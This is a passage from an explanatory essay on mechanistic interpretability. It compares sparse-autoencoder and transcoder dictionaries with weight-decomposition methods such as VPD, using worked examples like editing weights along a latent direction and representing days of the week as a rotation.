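Some researchers already combine the two. Cao and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who in 2025 used directions from existing SAEs to guide edits to a model's weights. The simplest such edit removes everything a weight matrix writes along a latent's output direction **d**. If **d** is (1, 0) and the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). The edit is permanent, but it also removes whatever unrelated mechanisms in the matrix write along **d**. A weight decomposition could in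 principle separate those mechanisms first.

Chen and colleagues did the reverse in 2025, changing a model's weights so that its SAE represents it better. This reduces the SAE's error without making the SAE larger. However, the resulting explanation describes the adapted model, and the original may compute differently.

Each method can also check the other. Cao and colleagues used an independent SAE to test whether a weight component's output matches the meaning of the text that activates it. They found the latent that each component affected most, then asked a language model whether the component and the latent respond to similar text. A poor match is hard to interpret, because the weight component may be meaningless or the SAE may have divided the activations badly.

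Researchers can use weights to check a dictionary more directly. If an SAE has separate latents for standing cats and sitting cats, a researcher could look at which subcomponents in later layers read these latents. If every subcomponent the model needs on texts where either latent is active reads both equally, the model probably has a single cat variable that the SAE has split. The four-layer model would be a good place to try this.

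guydar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, proposes starting a transcoder from the original MLP layer's weights. Copying each neuron ten times, dividing the copies' output by ten and adding a little noise would give a wide layer that already computes nearly the right answer. Training would then pull the copies apart into sparser latents. The author hasn't tested this. It might bring a transcoder closer to the original computation, but nothing in the usual training loss would keep it there.

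### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Sharkey's example of the days of the week helps distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. Some models place the seven days around a circle, so a seventh of a turn changes any day into the next. A transcoder could represent this change with seven latents, one active for each day, while a weight decomposition could represent it as a single rotation made of two rank-one subcomponents, both active for every day.

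Which description is shorter depends on what someone wants to explain. Explaining the layer's behaviour on one sentence about Tuesday takes one latent or two subcomponents, while explaining it on all seven days takes seven latents or the same two subcomponents. Dictionary training favours short descriptions of activations, whereas VPD training favours short descriptions of the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD's measure is only a stand-in for what they want, a short description of the computation.

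A researcher could test whether the model really uses a rotation by inserting an activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. A rotation would return a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. A transcoder whose latents fire only when the input is within about 20 degrees of their day would return nothing, because the halfway point is about 26 degrees from both days.

One could also test Bushnaq and colleagues' claim that transcoders predict less reliably on unfamiliar text by training both methods on the same text, then comparing how much each method's errors grow on a different kind of text. Their comparison on the four-layer model doesn't appear to include such a test.

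Other disputes depend on what the method is used for. Someone who wants to flag conversations about weapons needs a latent that fires on those conversations and rarely on others, and can measure its error rate directly. The latent may be useful even if no later layer uses it. The Apollo researchers object that features without a clean causal link to the model's computation could mislead people even in monitoring. This is a serious problem if the monitor has to detect what the model intends to do, but matters much less if it only has to recognise a topic.

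Bushnaq and colleagues also hope that people will one day design neural networks with the properties they want, and argue that this requires understanding algorithms in terms of weights. A dictionary of activations can't provide that understanding by itself, however accurate it becomes. Many people who use dictionaries to study an existing model aren't trying to design networks.
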